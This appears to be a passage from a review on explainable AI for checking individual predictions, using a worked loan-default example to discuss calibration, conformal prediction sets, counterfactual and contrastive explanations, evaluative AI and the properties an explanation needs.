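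A complete list of inputs prevents the most obvious double counting, but an outside fact can still overlap with an input. For example, if an applicant is new in her job because she lost the previous one while she was ill, the model's inputs already reflect one effect of the illness. *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, quotes a working paper in which the economist Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found this problem among radiologists. The radiologists gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own and did not allow for the overlap between the two. The economists conclude that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is usually better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI.

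### Combining an outside fact with the score

Many people handle a disagreement with the model by averaging the two estimates. If the officer correctly puts the risk for the hospital group at 0.30 and averages this with the model's 0.62, the result is 0.46, which is 16 points too high because half the weight goes to a prediction that leaves out the hospital stay. When the officer knows nothing extra, averaging gives the model too little weight, because the officer's own estimate is less accurate. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisors, similarly summarises earlier research as showing that people rely too much on algorithms when their own insights are more valuable, and too little when their insights are less valuable.

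*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* measured how much this habit of averaging increases prediction error. When participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, it raised their error by 20 to 61 per cent. In a second experiment, participants learned which features the algorithm used, but not how it worked. They became better at judging when and how far to depart from it, and their error fell by 25 per cent. In a third, the researchers encouraged participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information, which reduced the error by 34 per cent.

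*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes asking people how far an algorithm should adjust its forecast for information it did not use, instead of asking for their own forecast. A lender that did this would ask its officer by how many points the hospital stay should lower the model's 0.62. An officer who estimated the whole risk afresh would also make random errors about job tenure and income, which the model has already accounted for. The paper proves in simplified models that, because of such random errors, asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions. It assumes that the answer goes back into the algorithm, so it doesn't establish how well people would do if they made the final adjustment themselves.

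Reminding people that the model lacks some information may not be enough to improve their decisions. Holstein and colleagues asked 664 people to predict the prices of 24 houses with a model's help, and gave them feedback on the first 12. The model did not use all the features that participants could see. Participants who saw prompts about the missing features while they worked were more likely to combine the model's prediction with their own judgement, but their predictions were no more accurate. Among people with less experience of browsing homes, raising awareness of the missing features during training reduced accuracy, although prompts naming the specific features offset this.

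These results differ from those for product demand, perhaps because the tasks differ. In the housing study, some features were more informative than others, and participants had to judge for themselves how much a missing one mattered. A loan officer who knows that the score leaves out the hospital stay must likewise judge whether it should lower the risk by 5 points or by 30.

### How confident the model is

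A model can have the right facts about a case and still have been trained on too few cases like it. The most common measure of this is the model's confidence, which for a yes/no prediction usually means the probability it gives to the more likely outcome. For the applicant as first recorded, the model gives default a probability of 62 per cent. After the correction, it gives repayment a probability of 80 per cent. Fresz and colleagues also want an estimate of how confident anyone can be that the explanation matches what the model did.

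Confidence is informative only if it is calibrated, which means that the stated probabilities match what happens. About 62 per cent of applicants with a score of 0.62 should default, and a lender can check this by grouping past loans by score and counting the defaults. Even a calibrated score is an average, as the hospital example shows, and the lender can't tell from it how much evidence it is based on. The model could give 0.62 whether the lender knows of 50 earlier borrowers with the same three answers, of whom 31 defaulted, or 5,000, of whom 3,100 defaulted. With 50 borrowers, sampling error leaves the true rate anywhere between about 48 and 75 per cent, so it could be below the lender's limit of 50 per cent. With 5,000, the range is 61 to 63 per cent.

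### Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

A prediction set takes the place of a single prediction. It is a list of possible outcomes, built so that it contains the true one at least a chosen share of the time. The usual way to build it, conformal prediction, needs some past cases with known outcomes that the developers did not use for training. Suppose the lender has nine such loans and wants the set to be right 80 per cent of the time. For each loan, it looks up the probability that the model had given to what actually happened. In descending order, the nine values are

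$$0.90,\; 0.90,\; 0.83,\; 0.83,\; 0.80,\; 0.79,\; 0.70,\; 0.32,\; 0.20$$

The last two are defaults that the model had thought unlikely. With $n$ past cases and a tolerated error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the value in position

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 10 \times 0.8 \rceil = 8$$

which is 0.32. The set for a new applicant then contains every outcome to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.32. For the applicant as first recorded, the model gives 0.62 to default and 0.38 to repayment, so the set contains both. At this level of reliability the model can't settle the question. After the correction, repayment has a probability of 0.80 and default only 0.20, so the set contains repayment alone.

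The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new applicant comes from the same population as the nine borrowers, the probability the model gives to her true outcome is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. Eight of those places are at or above the cut-off. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor or badly calibrated, because a poor model produces larger sets.

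However, the 80 per cent is an average over all applicants. The sets could be right for 90 per cent of people in long-standing jobs and for far fewer of those in new ones. The assumption about the population also fails in lending, because the lender has no outcomes for the applicants it refused. None of the nine loans resembles the application with a score of 0.62, and the guarantee does not cover it. Holstein and colleagues describe the same lack of outcomes, the "selective labels problem", in child welfare, where an agency learns what an investigation would find only if someone decides to investigate.

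### Distance from the training data

A more direct approach is to measure how far a case lies from those the model learned from. With three yes/no inputs, the lender can count the training cases that share all three answers. With hundreds of inputs, hardly any two cases match exactly, so developers have to define a distance, such as the distance to the nearest few training cases. The result depends on which inputs they include and how they weight them. Checking each input separately can miss unusual combinations. One-bedroom apartments are common, and so are apartments with several bathrooms, but one-bedroom apartments with several bathrooms are rare. A formula still produces a price for such an apartment, with no sign that anything is unusual.

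The red message in the apartment experiment shows that a warning about an unusual case can work. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues wrote that message themselves and suggest that a second model could detect such cases automatically. Their experiment did not test wrong warnings, which a second model would sometimes give. The second model would also miss a case that is unusual only because of something the inputs don't record, such as a stay in hospital.

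Showing similar past cases with their outcomes serves some of the same purposes, and in Chen and colleagues' experiment it helped to expose the model's errors. Fresz and colleagues are more sceptical about using such cases in a plausibility check, because they think the cases are not specific enough to the decision at hand and require too much interpretation.

### Showing confidence compared with showing explanations

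In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested which kind of information helps people decide when to rely on a model. In the first of two experiments, 72 people recruited online judged from eight facts about a person whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. For each case, they answered alone, received information from the model, and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Some participants saw how often the model was right about similar people, for example "7 times out of 10". The researchers drew cases evenly from all levels of the model's confidence, so the model was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants were right 65 per cent of the time on their own.

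Participants who saw the model's confidence adopted its answer more often when confidence was above 80 per cent, while those who did not see it relied on the model about equally at all levels. Seeing the confidence therefore helped people trust the model selectively, but it did not make their final answers more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between human and machine errors. Participants were less accurate than the model even when it was unsure, so they gained nothing by using their own answer instead. When the model was very sure, they seldom disagreed with it anyway.

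The experiment also tested the effect of giving participants a fact that the model did not use. Some participants worked with a model that left out marital status, which the screen marked as extra information for them. This made no significant difference to how much they relied on the model. Leaving out marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84 to 83 per cent, so participants had little to gain from knowing it.

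In the second experiment, nine people saw a bar chart of Shapley values instead of the confidence. They relied on the model about equally whatever its confidence, like the people who had seen neither. The researchers had thought that explanations might reveal uncertainty, because in a doubtful case no fact stands out or the facts point in different directions. In the loan example, the contributions add up to the score, so an officer could in principle work out the confidence from them, but a plain number is much easier to read. The experiment shows that the bars were a poor substitute for the number, but nine people in each group were too few to rule out a small benefit.

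More recent work mostly agrees that confidence affects people more than explanations do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports an experiment in which about 200 people saw AI advice with an explanation of the system's uncertainty, an explanation of its verdict, or no explanation. The type of explanation did not affect how confident they were in their decisions. They were more confident when the system's certainty was high, but only by about 0.2 to 0.4 points on a seven-point scale. A person's own confidence can matter more. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence before seeing the AI's answer lowered the odds of adopting a conflicting recommendation by about 42 per cent.

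*Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews earlier experiments with similar results. In one, explanations led people to accept more recommendations but did not improve their performance more than a display of confidence did. In another, stated confidence affected whether people believed an answer, but the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted it. Hedged wording made people accept fewer answers without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

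In contrast, *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that when people answered quiz-style questions with an AI, its confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched to its answer. Explanations that referred to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12 per cent. The kind of task may explain the difference, because people can check whether the cited words in a question support the answer but cannot verify a predicted default by rereading the file.

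Explanations may also have no effect unless people can see the facts of the case. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), some participants saw counterfactuals that gave a range of input values instead of a single one. They relied on the model more than people without explanations when they could see all the features, but not when the researchers hid key features. The study measured reliance, which is useful only when the model is right.

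Confidence is therefore the better guide to when a prediction needs a closer look, at least where people can't verify the reasons themselves. Whether the closer look improves the decision depends on what the person can add, such as a corrected entry or a fact the model lacks.

### When a local explanation needs a global one beside it

Fresz and colleagues think local explanations should be enough for a plausibility check, because the check concerns a single decision. They add that seeing explanations for many cases could help people learn a system's limits. Experiments have given conflicting results on whether people also benefit from a global explanation. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, try to resolve the conflict by sorting studies according to the task participants performed.

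The survey found that global explanations helped when people used tables of data to predict a future outcome, such as whether someone would reoffend. In these tasks the link between the data and the prediction is hard to see, and people value knowing how each variable affects the result. By this account, the loan officer's work is one of these tasks. With text or images, global explanations added work without improving performance, because people could inspect the relevant passage or patch themselves. The survey also concluded that experts rely more on global explanations than novices do, because experts can often judge a case from the raw data and mainly want to know how the model works.

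The evidence for this division is weak. The survey cites only a few studies, and it cites one of them as showing both a benefit and no benefit. Its overview lists another study that found no benefit as using numerical data, which does not fit the pattern. Only 12 of the 41 papers it lists tested the system's intended users. Ziadeh and Knoche also recommend global explanations for some text and image tasks, so that tired users know what the AI is likely to miss.

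The loan example gives a firmer reason to include some global information. The officer can't learn from the contributions of +29, +19.5 and −6.5 points how the lender defines a missed payment, how many borrowers in new jobs the model learned from, or how often scores near 0.62 have proved right. Without these facts about the model as a whole, the officer can't judge whether it had the right information and enough experience. The officer doesn't need the model's formula, which distracted people from the case in the apartment experiments. A short description would be enough, like the "model cards" in which some developers report a model's training data, intended use and known biases. Most of it stays the same across applications, so the officer could study it once and refer to it when reading the local explanations.

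## Weighing the alternatives and choosing what to do

A loan officer who doubts a predicted risk of 0.62 usually expected a different prediction. For example, if the applicant has a high income, the officer may have expected the model to rate her a safe borrower and want to know why it didn't. An officer who had expected a borderline score would have a different question about the same prediction. Checking whether a prediction is plausible therefore means comparing it with at least one other outcome, and an explanation helps only if it addresses the difference between them.

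### Why this outcome and not another

A contrastive explanation gives the reason a model predicted A rather than B, where B (the "foil") is the outcome the reader had in mind. A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have produced B. The two often involve different facts. In *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions*, Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues (2023) generate both for a decision tree that rates people's risk of coronary heart disease as high or low. In one example, the tree rates a 58-year-old man as high risk. About 60 per cent of men aged 43 to 60 with borderline HDL cholesterol (the "good" kind) are at low risk, but none of those who also have high total cholesterol are, so high total cholesterol is the contrastive reason. The counterfactual explanation is that the tree would rate him as low risk if either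 his total cholesterol fell to a lower category or his HDL cholesterol became optimal.

A decision tree tests facts in a fixed order, which determines where the largest drop occurs, but the loan model has no such order. If the officer starts with the applicant's high income, the expected risk is 0.15. Learning next of her short time in the job raises it to 0.24, and the missed payments then raise it to 0.62, so they look like the main reason. If the officer learns of the missed payments before the short time in the job, they raise the risk only to 0.33. The short time in the job then raises it to 0.62 and looks like the main reason instead. A contrastive explanation that named only one of the two would therefore be arbitrary.

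A counterfactual avoids this problem because it compares two complete applicants. The usual way to find one is to look for the smallest permitted change that alters the outcome:

$$\min_{x' \in A} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') \le 0.50$$

Here $x$ stands for the applicant's actual inputs, $x'$ for the altered ones and $f$ for the model. The distance $d$ measures the size of the change, $A$ is the set of permitted alternatives, and 0.50 is the lender's limit.

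In the loan example, $d$ can simply count the altered answers. The search also needs exact predictions for the altered applicants, which the earlier table of averages does not contain. Suppose three in ten applicants are new in their jobs. The expected prediction of 0.33 for people with missed payments and a high income is then an average over those with a short time in the job, who score 0.62, and those with a long time, who score $f_{\text{long}}$:

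$$0.33 = 0.3 \times 0.62 + 0.7 \times f_{\text{long}}, \quad\text{so}\quad f_{\text{long}} \approx 0.21$$

If one in ten applicants has missed payments, the same arithmetic gives the other predictions for people with a high income.

| | No missed payments | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| Long time in the job | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Short time in the job | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Changing either of the two unfavourable answers brings the risk below 0.50, while changing the income only raises it. The search therefore finds the two counterfactuals from the first section. They are equally small, and the choice of $A$ determines whether both count. Advice for the applicant should leave out the missed payments, which she can't undo. Maruf and colleagues exclude changes of age and gender for a similar reason. An officer checking the prediction should include the missed payments, because the record of them may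 be wrong.

The result also depends on how $d$ compares changes in different numerical inputs, such as another year in the job and another $1,000 of income. Developers often divide each change by how much that input normally varies, but another scale could give a different nearest counterfactual.

### Why a contribution is not the effect of a change

The applicant's predicted risk would fall by 41 points, from 0.62 to 0.21, if she had been in her job a long time, yet the Shapley value of her short time in the job was only 19.5 points. Part of the gap is because the counterfactual compares her with someone who has been in the job a long time, while a Shapley value compares her with the average applicant, and three in ten applicants are also new in their jobs. An officer who knew this could divide 19.5 by 0.7 to correct for it, but would get only 28 points.

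The rest of the gap comes from the interaction with missed payments. If a person is known to have missed payments, a short time in the job instead of a long one adds more than 40 points to the expected risk. If the payment history is unknown, it adds about 14. The Shapley value averages over all orders in which the features can be added, and in half of them time in the job is added before the missed payments are known. This applicant has missed payments, so only the larger effect is relevant to her.

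The contributions also make the difference between the two facts look larger than it is. At 29 points, missed payments seem to matter about 50% more than the short time in the job. But removing the missed payments would lower the risk by 42 points, and a longer time in the job would lower it by 41.

*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (2020) argues that an input can have a large importance weight without affecting the decision, and that such weights are not enough to show how inputs influence decisions. Suppose the lender's limit were 0.15 instead of 0.50. The three contributions would stay the same, because they explain the score. But changing only the missed payments or only the time in the job would no longer be enough, since the resulting risks of 0.20 and 0.21 would still lead to a refusal. The applicant would need both changes, which would lower her risk to 0.10. An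 officer can't work out from the contributions which changes would be enough, even knowing the limit.

### When the prediction contradicts an expectation

A reader's expectation often rests on one conspicuous fact. Maruf and colleagues built a system that looks for such facts and mentions them in the explanation. It compares how common an outcome is overall with how common it is among people to whom a particular fact applies. If that fact makes an outcome other than the predicted one seem likely, the system describes the expectation and then explains why the prediction differs. It also covers facts that seem important but had no effect on the prediction.

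One example concerns admission to a childcare centre. In the data, 54 per cent of children who already have good childcare go on the waiting list, and only 11 per cent get priority. The tree nevertheless gives one such child priority. The explanation begins with the fact that children with good childcare would normally go on the waiting list. It then adds that children in average health whose parents have challenging jobs almost always get priority, even if their current childcare is good.

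For the loan, such an explanation would first show that applicants with a high income have a lower predicted risk than average (0.15 compared with 0.20). It would then show that the risk is 0.62 for those who also have missed payments and a short time in the job.

Maruf and colleagues asked 83 people to compare these explanations with basic ones that only listed the facts the tree had used. Forty-one people judged childcare cases, and 42 judged whether customers would leave a telecommunications company. Participants guessed the outcome before they saw the prediction. In the childcare cases, they preferred the longer explanation 112 times and the basic one 45 times. In the telecommunications cases, the figures were 117 and 78, and the preference was significant only when the prediction differed from the participant's guess.

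In the childcare cases, the longer explanation also helped more when participants had guessed the AI's prediction wrong. They rated how well each explanation helped them understand the AI's reasoning, from 1 to 5. The longer explanation scored 3.61 whether or not they had guessed correctly, while the basic one scored 3.20 after a correct guess and 2.66 after a wrong one. After a correct guess, participants also found more irrelevant, misleading or contradictory material in the longer explanation. A lender could therefore ask officers what they expect before showing them the prediction, and add the longer explanation only when the prediction differs.

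The system inferred plausible expectations from statistics that participants also saw, and had no information about what they actually expected. The longer explanations had about 60 words and the basic ones 29, so their length may have contributed to the ratings. Participants in the childcare cases were also more willing to act on a prediction after reading the longer explanation. The study did not test whether they acted more often on correct predictions than on wrong ones, which matters because an explanation that resolves a justified doubt can do harm.

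### Evidence for and against each option

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, objects that contrastive explanations still justify the model's recommendation. They give reasons for the recommended option and against the others, but not reasons against the recommendation or for an alternative. He compares this with a friend who always gives an opinion and then justifies it. A more useful friend would ask what you were thinking of doing and give reasons for and against it.

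Miller calls his alternative "evaluative AI". The system helps the decision-maker narrow down the options but does not recommend one. The decision-maker then chooses which options to examine and sees the evidence for and against each. In his example, a doctor is diagnosing a skin lesion that could be any of seven conditions, and the system narrows these to three likely ones. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and its asymmetry, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool that generates such evidence from images and demonstrates it on skin cancer.

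Prediction sets, described in the previous section, are one way to narrow down the options. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) cites an experiment in which prediction sets helped people classify images more accurately.

Miller bases the proposal on research showing that experts tend to use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In a study he cites of trainee anaesthetists, the best decisions came from those who quickly formed a view and then looked for evidence against it. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. Miller intends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. He expects it to take more mental effort than a recommendation and accepts that people may ignore the evidence it presents,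 as they often ignore explanations.

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, turned the proposal into numbers with a measure called the weight of evidence. For an option $h$ and a fact $e$, it is the difference

$$W(h, e) = \log P(e \mid h) - \log P(e \mid \text{not } h)$$

where "not $h$" means that one of the other options is true. A positive value means that the fact is more common when $h$ is true, so it counts as evidence for $h$, and a negative value counts against it. In the loan example, assume that the model's averages match actual default rates. Missed payments are then 2.7 times as common among borrowers who default as among those who repay, a short time in the job is 1.7 times as common, and a high income 0.7 times. Using natural logarithms, the weights for default are +0.98, +0.54 and −0.35.

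When there are only two possible outcomes, evidence for one is evidence against the other, so the weights for repayment are the same numbers with opposite signs. Displaying both sides therefore shows the officer little that a feature attribution doesn't already show. Miller's proposal offers more when there are three or more possibilities, as in the skin example.

Adding up the weights can also mislead. The average risk of default is 0.20, which gives odds of 0.25 before any facts are known. Multiplying these odds by the three ratios gives 0.81, or a risk of 0.45, and the lender would approve the loan. The true risk is 0.62. The estimate is too low because adding the weights treats missed payments and a short time in the job as independent evidence, when the danger comes from having both. The classifier in the experiment by Le and colleagues makes a similar independence assumption.

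### How well the proposal has worked

In that experiment, 302 laypeople judged whether each of 12 American houses had a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction with the evidence for it. Another saw only the evidence about the predicted price, without being told which price that was, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices but no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model predicted half of the prices correctly.

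Participants who saw evidence on all three prices gave the most accurate probabilities. They chose the model's answer in 53 per cent of cases where it was wrong, compared with 74 per cent among those who saw the prediction. But when the model was right, they chose a different answer more often, in 24 per cent of cases compared with 18 per cent. All three groups took about 18 minutes in total.

The value of this trade-off depends on how often the model is wrong. People shown evidence on all the options accepted about 21 fewer of every 100 wrong predictions, but rejected about 7 more of every 100 correct ones. If these rates stayed the same with a better model, the gain would disappear by the time the model was right in about 76 per cent of cases, even if everyone who rejected a wrong prediction then chose the right price. A lender with a more accurate model than that could lose accuracy by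 withholding the prediction.

Showing people evidence on all the options also fails when that evidence is misleading. In a second experiment, 95 people did the same task and explained their answers. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price was favourable, and every participant chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high". On other houses, participants who saw evidence for all three prices noticed that two were about equally likely and turned to the features they considered most important.

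Kornowicz's results were less favourable. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four people earned more than the median income. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation, evidence, or both. The evaluative AI group could open the evidence for and against with two buttons. This group had the worst average score, but the differences in score between groups were not statistically significant. The group took about 52 seconds per person assessed, compared with 41 for people who worked alone or saw only a recommendation. Reported mental effort did not differ significantly between groups.

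Only 63 per cent of the evaluative AI group opened evidence in every round. Participants with any kind of AI support mentioned fewer of the person's characteristics when describing their reasoning than people working alone, which suggests that they thought less about the case. The task was unfavourable to Miller's proposal, because it had only two outcomes and the evidence consisted of ordinary SHAP values split into positive and negative. Each participant made only four estimates, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

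A recommendation can change how people decide even when it leaves their accuracy unchanged. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. The simulated AI was right 70 per cent of the time. The researchers used signal detection theory, which distinguishes how well people tell true from false cases and how much evidence they require before saying yes. The measures are

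$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)]$$

where $H$ is the share of present themes that a person accepts, $F$ is the share of absent themes that the person accepts, and $Z$ converts a share into units of the standard normal distribution. A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a higher $c$ means that the person requires more evidence.

Overall accuracy and $d'$ did not differ significantly between groups. Participants who saw a recommendation needed less evidence than those without AI, whether or not they could also explore alternative interpretations alongside it. Those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation needed roughly as much evidence as people without AI but took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per case compared with 28.9 for people who saw only a recommendation.

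The lower threshold, which Benk and Miller call a "hidden bias", is not necessarily a fault. Participants without AI were already reluctant to accept a theme, so a lower threshold meant fewer missed themes as well as more false ones. If a lender's officers began to require less evidence before predicting default, they would refuse more people who would repay and grant fewer loans that went unpaid. Whether this helped the lender would depend on how much it loses from each kind of mistake.

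These experiments support withholding the recommendation when a model is often wrong, a case has several possible outcomes and the person has time. They give little reason to do so for routine loans. More elaborate forms of the idea are still at an early stage. In a research agenda, *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose basing the approach on computational argumentation, which represents claims and the conflicts between them in a form a computer can evaluate. They also envisage several models debating the options.

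### From a prediction to a choice of action

A loan officer who accepts the predicted risk of 0.62 still has to decide what to do, and that depends partly on what each result is worth. A limit of 0.50 makes sense if a default costs the lender as much as a repaid loan earns. Suppose both amounts are $1,000. With a risk of 0.62, the average result of granting the loan is

$$0.38 \times 1{,}000 - 0.62 \times 1{,}000 = -240$$

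so the lender should refuse. If a guarantor covers 60 per cent of the loss, a default costs only $400, and the average result becomes a profit of $132. The officer can accept the prediction and still grant the loan. No explanation of the score contains these amounts. Miller concedes that neither current explanations nor evaluative AI help people determine what the possible outcomes are worth to those affected.

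Lending half as much would halve both the gain and the loss, for an average loss of $120. It would be profitable only if the smaller repayments made the applicant much less likely to default. The model can't predict whether they would, because loan size is not one of its inputs. Even if it were, the model's predictions might not show the effect of lending less, because people who take out small loans may default less often for other reasons, such as having fewer debts.

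The same difficulty arises whenever someone acts to change the predicted outcome. A model can predict well from facts that don't cause the outcome, and a cause can be useless for prediction if other inputs already carry the same information. The heart disease tree described by Maruf and colleagues does not use blood pressure or diabetes, because they did not make its predictions more accurate. For one 45-year-old non-smoker rated as low risk, the system's explanation therefore includes the statement that the prediction would stay the same if his blood pressure changed or he developed diabetes. This is true of the tree, but it would be terrible medical advice, because high blood pressure and diabetes both raise the risk of heart disease.

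The choice is harder in an example from Amarasinghe and colleagues, where a model flagged a police officer as at risk of misconduct or unjustified force after a series of stressful dispatches. Whether calmer duties would help depends on what causes such incidents.

Suppose that 10 per cent of police officers with many stressful dispatches are involved in an incident within a year, compared with 4 per cent of those with few. In one department, stress causes the difference, and moving an officer to calmer duties lowers their risk from 10 to 4 per cent. In another, dispatches have no effect, and hot-tempered officers have a risk of 12 per cent and calm officers 2 per cent, whatever their duties. But commanders prefer to send hot-tempered officers to tense situations, so hot-tempered officers make up 80 per cent of those with many stressful dispatches and 20 per cent of the rest. The average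 risks are again 10 and 4 per cent, but moving an officer to calmer duties does not change their risk.

If neither department records its officers' temper, a model trained on these figures would make the same predictions in both, and its explanations would be the same too, however faithful the method. A counterfactual would correctly show that fewer stressful dispatches lower the prediction, but only a supervisor in the first department could learn from it what would happen to the officer.

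Even if stressful dispatches do cause incidents, reassigning an officer helps only if the effect wears off soon enough to matter, and stress built up over years may not disappear after a few quiet months. Someone else also has to answer the calls. If the calls themselves create the risk, swapping duties with a colleague lowers the officer's risk from 10 per cent to 4 but raises the colleague's from 4 to 10, and the department can expect as many incidents as before. Reassignment reduces the total only if the colleague copes better with such calls, or if spreading them more evenly keeps anyone from being overwhelmed.

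The best evidence would come from a trial in which the department reassigned a randomly chosen half of the flagged officers and compared how many incidents followed in each group, including incidents involving the colleagues who took over their calls. Random selection matters because supervisors might otherwise reassign the officers they were most worried about, and the two groups would differ from the start. If a trial is impossible, the department could study past changes of duty that had nothing to do with an officer's conduct, such as a routine rotation. This also requires assuming that the officers who rotated were otherwise similar to those who did not.

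Such a trial would show whether reassignment works on average, but not whether explanations help supervisors choose among reassignment, counselling and training. To test that, the department could show supervisors explanations for a random half of the flagged officers, let them choose an intervention for each officer in both halves, and compare the results. No one seems to have published a study of this kind. The example from Amarasinghe and colleagues illustrates how an explanation might be used and does not come from a trial.

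The closest evidence is a second study by Maruf and colleagues, in which 89 people imagined being patients and chose follow-up questions about a prediction. When their goal was to change the predicted outcome, they gave the highest rank to the question of which changes would lead to a different prediction, and they rated the answers as very useful. The ratings measured how helpful the answers seemed, not whether following the answers would have prevented heart disease, which depends on medical evidence that was not in the tree.

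Until there is better evidence, a supervisor can use an explanation to decide what to look into. Asking the officer about the stressful dispatches takes little effort and does no great harm if the dispatches turn out to be irrelevant. Changing two people's duties based on the explanation alone is much harder to justify.

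## From tasks to requirements

Each of the five tasks in a plausibility check starts with a question. A lender can turn the question into a requirement by asking what information would answer it, and then which property an explanation needs to supply that information. For example, an officer who weighs the alternatives asks what would have to be different for the model to predict repayment. The answer is a set of changes that would bring the predicted risk below 0.50. The contributions of +29, +19.5 and −6.5 points don't include such changes, even if they are accurate. The officer's explanation therefore needs contrastivity, meaning that it shows why the model predicted this outcome and not another.

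*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) applies the same reasoning to two other people with a stake in a loan. A compliance employee must decide whether the model based its recommendation on an illegal attribute such as gender. This employee needs a long, faithful explanation that includes every input the model used, however little it counted, and any statement that gender played no part must be true. A refused applicant who wants to know what to change may prefer a short explanation of the same prediction, with only the most influential factors.

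When choosing an explanation, it is more useful to know its properties than the name of the method that produced it. Nofshin and colleagues point out that one earlier study found LIME best for answering what-if questions about a model, while another found a method based on prototypes best, and the results don't explain the difference. If researchers know which property helped, they can look for it in any method.

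Nofshin and colleagues tested this approach on simulated users and then real ones. Faithfulness mattered for spotting a forbidden input and for predicting the model's output. For what-if questions, the important property was robustness, which broadly means that similar cases get similar explanations. The value of short explanations depended on how much mental effort users could put in. All these tasks concern what the model does, and users need an explanation to do them. A loan officer also has to judge whether the prediction is credible, and can do part of that from the file without an explanation, so the findings apply only partly to the officer's work.

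### The twelve properties

The most widely used list of properties comes from Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*. They collected 606 papers from twelve computer science conferences, and 312 of the papers introduced an explanation method. Of those 312, one in three supported the method only with anecdotal evidence, meaning selected examples that looked convincing, and one in five tested it with users. To sort the ways of evaluating explanations, they defined twelve properties whose names all begin with "Co".

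Fresz and colleagues adopted these twelve properties and worked out which a plausibility check needs. The table gives the result, with the original name in brackets where it differs.

| Property | What it describes | Needed for a plausibility check? |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness (correctness) | How far the explanation matches what the model computed | Yes |
| Completeness | How much of what drove the prediction it covers | Yes, balanced against length |
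| Consistency | Whether identical inputs always give the same explanation | Yes |
| Continuity | Whether similar cases get similar explanations | No |
| Contrastivity | Whether it shows why this outcome and not another | Yes |
| Feature complexity (covariate complexity) | How complex its features and their combinations are | Yes, as far as the reader can follow |
| Compactness | How long it is | Yes, balanced against completeness |
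| Presentation (compositionality) | Its format and organisation | No |
| Confidence | How certain the prediction and the explanation are | Yes, for both |
| Fit to the reader (context) | How well it suits the reader's needs | Yes |
| Coherence | How far it agrees with what the reader already believes | No |
| Reader control (controllability) | Whether the reader can adjust or question it | Yes |

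Fresz and colleagues add five properties of the process around an explanation. One is permanent storage, which a plausibility check always needs. Another is consilience, the agreement between different methods, which they accept in place of faithfulness where nobody can guarantee it. The other three are how soon the explanation has to be ready, whether it covers a prediction, a model or the training data, and whether people can object to it.

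### How the requirements follow from the check

Faithfulness comes first because a director can't meaningfully assess a prediction using an unfaithful explanation. Fresz and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation that sounds convincing may even increase automation bias or hinder proper scrutiny.

To reject a prediction because it rests on a sensitive attribute, a decision-maker needs an explanation that is both complete and faithful. Suppose a lender's model adds 4 points to an applicant's risk because of her gender, and the explanation lists only the three largest contributions, all larger than 4. Every number in it is correct, but the loan officer doesn't learn about the gender effect. The officer also doesn't learn about it if the explanation covers all inputs but wrongly puts gender at zero.

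Explanations must be consistent because directors are usually laypeople. If one run of an explanation method puts the missed payments first and the next run puts the short time in the job first, a specialist might trace the difference to random sampling or a setting. A director can't, and would be left with two accounts of one prediction. Developers can make a method consistent by fixing its random numbers so that every run repeats the first, but this doesn't make the explanation more accurate.

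The explanation needs to be contrastive because a director chooses between courses of action. Fresz and colleagues consider it a precondition that the explanation lets the director distinguish the prediction from the relevant alternatives.

Feature complexity concerns how much of the model's structure the explanation preserves. Fresz and colleagues would ideally want an explanation's features and interactions to be as complex as the model's, as long as a layperson can still understand them. In the loan example, the officer can use the table of expected predictions to calculate how many points each fact adds alone and how many more each combination adds. A simpler explanation would lose some of this detail.

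| Fact or combination | Points added to the risk |
|---|---|
| Missed payments | +20 |
| Short time in the job | +10 |
| High income | −5 |
| Missed payments with short time in the job | +20 |
| Missed payments with high income | −2 |
| Short time in the job with high income | −1 |
| All three | 0 |

These entries add up to 42 points, as do the three Shapley values, which split each combination equally between the facts in it. Missed payments, for instance, get 20 + 10 − 1 = 29 points. The longer list shows that the combination of missed payments and a new job adds as much risk as missed payments alone, which the Shapley values don't show. An officer might well accept that missed payments matter but doubt that a new job should make them so much worse.

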